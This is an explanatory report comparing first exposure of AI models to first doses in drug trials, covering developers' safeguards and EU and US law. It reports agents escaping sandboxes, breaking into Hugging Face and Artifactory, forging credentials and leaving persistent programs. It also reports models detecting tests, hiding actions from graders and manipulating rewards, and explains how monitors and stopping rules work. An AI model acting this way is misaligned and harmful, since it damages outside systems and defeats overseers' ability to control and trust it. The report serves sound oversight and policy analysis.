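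The review also guarded only against the risks of internal use, and the model had already been using tools in training before the review took place. Anthropic used software to examine several hundred thousand training records. The model tried to get round the network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in reaching the internet in about 0.01%. In 300,000 episodes, that would be about 150 attempts and 30 successes. The model used the connection only to download data that helped with its task. Still, if a model has already been on the internet during training, a cautious introduction afterwards is not equivalent to the first dose in a drug trial.

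### Why an early exposure can be one of the strongest

In a drug trial the first volunteers get the lowest dose, but some of the earliest tests of an AI model are designed to find the most it can do, so testers remove whatever might hold it back. In the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's agents ran without the usual filters, and some had unusually large budgets. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also on sale, but with more safeguards.

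Early versions of a model can also behave worse than later ones, as happened with Mythos Preview. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic considers the final version greatly improved. While a drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, a model's first users may get a version whose safety training is incomplete.

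Testers cannot start with a low dose as a drug trial does, because they learn little from a model that refuses or gives up early about what a determined user could get out of it. But they can test the sandbox first. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. People supervise the attempt closely, with no internet connection and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The model is told to stop and report if it gets out. The testers should start the hundreds or thousands of runs of the actual test only after this check.

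This is a sensible use of the sentinel idea, since closely supervised attempts come before the main test. Anthropic would like testers to spend a long time on these attempts, because the main test gives the model so many chances to find a flaw. Even long supervised attempts could miss something. OpenAI's agents got through Artifactory in May partly by sharing tips, which a model working alone could not do.

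Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than telling the model it has no access, because that may be false.

A test of how an agent behaves on the web is more informative if the agent can use the web, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that benefit against the risk. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. These restrictions reduce exposure immediately, but the first realistic trial of some abilities may now take place during internal use or after release.

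### Models that suspect a test

A drug acts the same way inside and outside a trial, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025. One set of tests gave the model opportunities to take actions such as attempting a murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In a system card passage that Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic declined to publish the full results because the model's output often mentioned being tested, in all three basic scenarios, and the company did not trust the behaviour to be representative.

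A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its output. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests.

How much this matters depends on which scenarios make the model suspicious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 29% of the time, regardless of the scenario, the measured rate is 0.71%, a tolerable error. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, the measured rate is 0.05%, a twentieth of the true one. The second case is a particular worry for tests of extreme behaviour, because a scenario that offers the model a chance to commit murder is easier to recognise as artificial than a request to fix some code.

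Researchers have partial remedies. In the 24-hour review, Anthropic repeated its automated audit on a version of the model whose internal activity it had altered to suppress awareness of being tested. It also replayed coding requests from staff, which look real because they came from actual work. But the altered model may still have some awareness that researchers can't detect, and a replay cannot show what the model would have done next if its actions had taken effect.

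Models can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers incidents in which some models took real systems for simulated ones. A test is more dangerous when the model is careless because it thinks nothing is real. If the model is instead careful because it thinks somebody is watching, the test is less informative. An assessor who hears that a model "knows when it is being tested" should ask which of these behaviors the developer has seen.

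### What developers now watch, and when they stop

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then worked through the suspended runs one by one. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of research runs were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard. Many of these involved Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities.

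OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning available to them. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, which is a substantial amount. When a developer describes its monitoring as comprehensive, an outsider can ask how much computing power the monitoring uses.

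OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The second half of this rule closely resembles a drug trial's stopping rule, which requires only that the drug be a possible cause of a serious reaction. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents misusing Artifactory and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false, and they could not have done so because the agents really were misusing Artifactory. But the rule applies only to alerts rated most severe, so a lot depends on how an alert is rated.

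Waiting half an hour to stop a test can also be too long. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory at 20:15 on 26 June, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own. On 11 July they got a Hugging Face server to disclose secrets at 04:38 and posted the credentials on their message board 26 minutes later. A pause an hour after the first sign would have prevented most of the later damage, but the agents would already have had what they needed to continue elsewhere.

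Anthropic has automated the first response to suspicious behavior in its internal hacking tests. Its software checks for escape attempts, aggressive probing of the test environment and unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic, the software blocks a flagged action before it can run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company paused these tests while it built the system, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It had to modify the software for training, because a model that loses rewards whenever it is caught may learn to avoid detection.

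| Safeguard | Where it applies | Response to a serious alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring | Tool use in training and tests, for Sol-level models and above | Staff pause the activity unless they can rule out the alarm within 30 minutes |
| Anthropic's blocking software | Internal hacking tests | The software stops the action and ends the task |
| Anthropic's offline monitoring | Most other advanced agents used internally | Staff investigate afterwards |

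For most of its internal agents, Anthropic observes actions after they happen, although some agents also run in sandboxes or under software that can block them. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

Automatic stopping interrupts useful work when an alarm is false. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would face 100 false alarms a day, which would take 50 hours to check at half an hour each. People in that position start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. An assessor therefore needs the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, and should ask how often staff have stopped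 something.

### OpenAI's evidence that safeguards help

OpenAI has published some evidence that its safeguards would have made a large difference. After the break-in, it built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software can reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. In preliminary experiments, the equivalent set-up for Codex, its coding agent, also reduced the tendency to less than 1% of its original level. Codex also uses a second model to review risky actions before they run, and this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tested.

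These effects are large, and it is encouraging that fairly ordinary measures produced them, but how much they help depends on the number of runs. If 2% of 20,000 runs would otherwise compromise an outside system, a 100-fold reduction cuts the number of compromises from 400 to four, and even one may be enough to cause serious harm. OpenAI also deliberately removes some of these measures for hacking tests, so a test may have to run without them when the model is most dangerous.

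The finding about monitoring is more useful here, because monitoring can stay on during a hacking test. OpenAI says its August system would have given more than a day's warning. That would have been plenty of time to stop the test under the new 30-minute rule.

OpenAI measured all of this afterwards, when it already knew what the agents had done. It had also used that knowledge to improve the monitors it used to review old training records. If the deployed system shares any of those improvements, it had an advantage on this incident. Medical researchers who find a warning sign by re-examining patients from a failed trial would want to check it on new patients. The equivalent for OpenAI would be to plant unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in new runs and see whether the monitors and the people who receive the alerts respond in time.

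The agents also made detection fairly easy. OpenAI found that their written reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer. Other models may be less explicit. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a training episode in which Mythos Preview worked out how to hide its actions from a grader but did not mention this in its written reasoning. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity could in principle notice such concealment, which is a good reason not to rely on written reasoning alone. The replay of the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that the detectors would notice it.

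### What stopping can reverse

The body gradually removes most drugs after a volunteer stops taking them. But after an AI agent is stopped, people have to search for whatever it left behind, which may include copies of the model, stolen passwords and programs on other people's computers.

OpenAI took longer to find copies of its own model than it first seemed. By 23 July, four days after the alarm, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and the weights were locked away. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint, a saved version from the same family, still in light use. The checkpoint was on the company's own systems, and nobody had stolen it. OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original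 locations and began changing their keys. A developer that can overlook a version in its own research network would find it much harder to locate one on a stranger's computer.

Stolen credentials can keep working after the agent that found them is shut down. On 9 July, agents obtained Artifactory access tokens that were valid for a year. Anyone holding such a token can use it until it expires or someone cancels it. A more serious case followed on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to make a new administrator pass. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this, because the key and code would still have been in storage for the second model to use.

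Code that has already run elsewhere is even harder to undo. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents installed a program that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Such a program can keep running after the agent that installed it has stopped, and another agent can take it over. In OpenAI's own network, agents had replaced a trusted software package with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had run it, but someone still had to find and remove it. In the first hours of 20 July alone, responders disabled 311 of the storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The responders then began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch.

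Some of this harm is reversible. People can change passwords and rebuild servers. Private data is the main exception, since deleting it from a public site does not delete other people's copies. Developers can also return a model to an earlier state, which doctors cannot do with a patient. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to manipulate its grader, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the behavior appeared. But restoring a model does not repair the systems it has already changed, and it only works if someone saved a version from before the problem and can tell which one that is.

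Drug injuries can be permanent too. Stopping came too late for the patients who died after taking fialuridine, and few of the AI incidents of 2026 harmed anyone as severely. But stopping an ordinary drug trial does guarantee that the drug will not injure anyone who has not already taken it. A developer that stops an agent can offer the same guarantee only after finding every copy of the weights, cancelling every credential the agent could have taken and clearing every machine on which its code ran.

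## Who approves the first exposure and who bears its risk

The owners of those machines had no say in whether the agent should run. Before the first dose in a drug trial, a regulator must authorise the protocol, an ethics committee must agree and each volunteer must consent. The main laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and the European Union, do not require developers to get anyone's permission before training a general-purpose model, testing its hacking ability or letting staff use it. They mostly require plans and reports. In the EU, it is unclear whether even those duties apply to a model that is never released outside the company.

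### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law in late 2025, and their texts are nearly the same. According to Delaney and colleagues, a developer must publish a plan, redacted where necessary, for managing catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must follow its plan and report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must also review its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

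SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the law has to mention internal use separately. That is better than ignoring internal use, but neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply by carrying out a poor one. Kwon and Casper add that neither law defines "extensively". It is therefore unclear whether the term covers a research model that staff hardly use for their own work but run in tens of thousands of tests.

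The states also depend on what developers tell them, because they receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York does not. New York requires developers to register, but they do not have to register the systems they use internally.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. None of the known break-ins by agents under test came near that. The law's deadlines for reporting incidents are short, but they start only when someone discovers the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion, so even if the law had covered it, the 15-day reporting period would have begun in August.

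### What counts as deployment in the EU

Duties under the EU's AI Act have two main triggers. A company "places on the market" a model or system when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. It "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system for first use, which can include the company's own use. Only the first trigger appears in the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, so the term covers more than release.

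Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out how a model could fall under the Act although no outsider can use it:

1. The developer connects the model to tools and gives the result to its staff. The model is now part of an AI system.
2. Staff in the EU use the system, so the developer has put it into service for its own use there.
3. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.
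4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

This argument is persuasive for a coding agent that a company's European staff use every day. It is less persuasive for a test that only American staff run on American computers because, as Pistillo concedes, nobody knows how courts will interpret "in the Union".

The same recital exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission's guidelines take the same position. An agent that writes the training software for a commercial model is probably essential to a product. A hacking test is harder to classify, at least until the agent escapes and affects somebody's rights. A developer might therefore not know whether the law covered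 its test until it saw what the agent did.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice from July 2025. Signatories have to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, and may continue developing or using it only if they find those risks acceptable. They must also guard against models that commit sabotage or copy themselves to systems outside the developer's control. The code comes closest to a rule about first exposure, but the developer itself decides which risks are acceptable.

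| | California | New York | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, in separate clauses | Yes, in separate clauses | Disputed |
| Who decides that use may begin? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Routine reports | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | A model report when the model goes on the market |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, for signatories |

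### The research exemption

The Act exempts models and systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)). It also exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service (Article 2(8)).

Pistillo reads the first one narrowly. The Act separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either, so he borrows from a similar distinction in the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions that limit people's exposure. The AI equivalent might be a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it. A model that helps to build the company's next product would not qualify. Pistillo admits that the comparison is imperfect, since scientific research can also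 be very large, as with the Large Hadron Collider.

The second exemption matters more for the incidents of 2026, because it covers testing. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which does not obviously include an agent that gets out by accident. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover either company's tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its controlled environment. The Commission says that internal use, including this testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it will judge each case separately.

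The two models in the Hugging Face attack could come under different rules. GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale, and the duties for a model on the European market also cover its development. OpenAI never meant to sell the main research model, so weaker rules might apply to it, which would be odd because its agents did most of the damage. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such a model is out of scope, but the argument for including it depends on whether staff had already put it to use.

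Even on Pistillo's reading, much or all of training would remain outside the Act until the developer put the model into service. The imaginary coding agent in the earlier example might have been able to break into other companies from week 8, but the Act would not have applied until staff began using it in week 14. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, told MLex that the risk begins with "technological availability", not public release. He wants the Commission to clarify the exemption, and would change the Act if the broad reading turns out to be right.

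### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters) reports that the Commission began talking to both companies in July. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. By early September, according to MLex, the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies, and it had emerged that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website in another incident.

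OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin, who credits Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, the European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission still wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

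People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. The sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies could argue that the exemption covers that research, so the case may determine how far the Act applies.

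The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or up to $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, notes that refusing an information request or blocking a model evaluation is punishable in itself. The Commission's other powers are less clear. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market, but an open letter that Uuk summarises lists market removal among its powers. Removal would not affect a model that was never going on sale.

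### Voluntary audits and invited assessors

The American federal government has also turned to voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start a month before a common standard exists. An audit of a company's controls also falls short of review by an ethics committee, which decides whether a particular trial may begin.

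Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

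OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study what happens inside models. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

This is an improvement on six days at OpenAI's offices after the event, because an assessor who is present in the week of an alarm can ask why the test is still running. But unlike a bank examiner, who works for an authority that can give the bank orders, METR and the others are there by invitation. Their right to publish is also less useful when the company can remove the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It helps to check the agreed scope of a report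 first, since a sound report on one system does not cover the system next to it.

### Proposals to license AI as drugs are licensed

Several groups had proposed firmer oversight before any of this happened. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Safe before sale* (2023). It wanted regulators to examine safety evidence themselves at points throughout a model's development and use, funded by fees from developers. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stressed that the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market leads companies to produce evidence they would otherwise have little reason to gather.

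Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, was more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell examined "approval regulation", in which the government requires certain experiments and grants a licence partly on the results. They thought simply copying the FDA's model would suit advanced AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many parties build and adapt each system. They expected regulators to need better tests and experience with lighter rules before adopting approval regulation, but they did not reject the idea.

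The incidents of 2026 support at least two of those doubts. The harm did spread to outsiders, and the main model in the worst case was not a product at all. A gate at market entry would have done little about any of these:

| Incident | Position of the model | Effect of a gate at market entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI never meant to release the main model | It would never have applied |
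| Anthropic's intrusion, January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February | It would have come too late |
| AISI's hacking challenge, July | Testers had switched off the developers' filters | It would have judged the version with filters |
| The false police tip, July | Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025 | The model would already have passed |

A licensing requirement might still have helped indirectly. A company that needs a licence to sell its models has a reason to keep good records, and a regulator could refuse a licence to a developer that runs its laboratories carelessly. But the requirement gives the regulator no leverage over a company that does not plan to sell what it builds.

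Drug law requires permission before a drug is first given to a volunteer and again before it is sold. AI has no equivalent of the first requirement. In the United States, a company may not ship an unapproved drug across state lines, so permission to begin a human trial is technically an exemption from that ban. An AI developer can use a model internally without shipping it to anyone, so lawmakers who copied the FDA's power over sales would have to write the power over trials separately.

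The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper found that the bill had no means of enforcement against a system that its developer used only internally.

### Outsiders who never agreed

None of the organisations that agents broke into in 2026 had agreed to take part in a test, and two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. A drug-trial volunteer who feels ill can tell a doctor and leave, but these two organisations could not withdraw from a test they did not know about or claim compensation for it.

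A developer that expects to pay for only part of the damage a test causes may run tests that do more harm than good. Suppose a test is worth $10 million to the developer and has a 1% chance of doing $2 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $20 million, so the test does more harm than good on average. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $2 million, and the test looks worth running. Full liability would correct this without any permit, but only if the victims discover the damage and can trace it to the developer, and the developer can afford to pay.

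Developers can rarely get consent in advance from everyone a test might affect, because nobody knows which systems an agent will reach. They can recruit owners who agree to have their systems targeted, but the agent may still reach systems whose owners never agreed. Medical researchers have the same problem with the unknown contacts of an infectious volunteer, so they try to keep the risk to those people very low.

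The AI Act contains rules much like those of a drug trial, but for other systems. As adopted in 2024, it lets developers test certain "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people before sale. Participants must give informed consent, and an authority must approve the plan, though 30 days without a reply counts as approval. So European lawmakers foresaw that an AI test could harm people, but they had in mind people whom the tester could identify and ask for consent.

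For everyone else, a developer could at least arrange compensation before the test. European law already requires this for people injured in drug trials, and regulators criticised TeGenero's trial partly over its insurance. An insurer would also want to know how the sandbox works before setting a price. Prompt notice would help too, because a company that learns someone has its passwords can change them. These steps would not amount to consent, but they would move some of the cost back to those who chose to run the test.

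### The price of earlier approval

Requiring approval before training or internal use would slow AI companies down. In the United States, a drug developer may begin a trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects. Pistillo cites METR's finding that AI companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. A 30-day wait before internal use would take up half of that time or delay the release by a month. AI companies also give staff several versions of a model during training, and reviewing four of them in turn would take four months, by which time the first would be obsolete.

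An authority could avoid much of this by approving the conditions of testing instead of each model. A drug regulator approves a protocol once, and staff then work within it. An AI protocol would specify the network connections, monitoring and stopping rules, and require a new application when a model passed an agreed level of ability. That level would have to be set cautiously, because developers sometimes learn what a model can do only after staff have started using it.

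The need for secrecy is a more awkward objection. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of internal use could reveal a company's research strategy. News that a rival had moved much of its computing power to internal work could also push others to hurry. A full description of the safeguards might help a model evade them if the text ended up in training data. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish short summaries and give the details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. Drug companies already submit trade secrets to regulators on similar terms.

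Their paper also includes a good example of what outsiders can add. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. A regulator would need people who can do this work. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is at most 1.3 people for each of the more than 30 companies that received information requests. An understaffed authority would either delay every company or approve whatever it received. The Next Web also reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed.

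An official who had to certify that a model was safe would rely on the same tests that METR considers inadequate for ruling out misalignment, and the certificate could make people less careful. The TGN1412 drug trial had also been approved before it injured its volunteers. An inspector can more easily check the conditions of a test, such as whether a sandbox has an outside connection, who receives the alarms at night, and how long it takes to stop every run.

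Permits could also reduce safety testing. If a developer needs a permit for a hacking test but not for ordinary development, it may run fewer hacking tests and learn later what its model can do. Exempting safety research would encourage companies to call any work safety research. It would also exempt tests meant to measure danger, where the worst incidents of 2026 happened. A fairer rule would depend on exposure, whatever the purpose of the run. Thousands of capable agents with a route to the internet would need a permit, but a small model on an isolated computer would not.

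The case for outside approval is strongest when a developer wants to restart after an escape. A European drug trial that stops because of a safety problem needs new authorisation before dosing resumes. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, the agents got out again within a day, through flaws its engineers had missed. An outside reviewer might have missed the new flaws too, but a careful one would have found in the file that on-call staff had seen agents using a message board in June, and could have refused permission until OpenAI explained what the agents were doing there.
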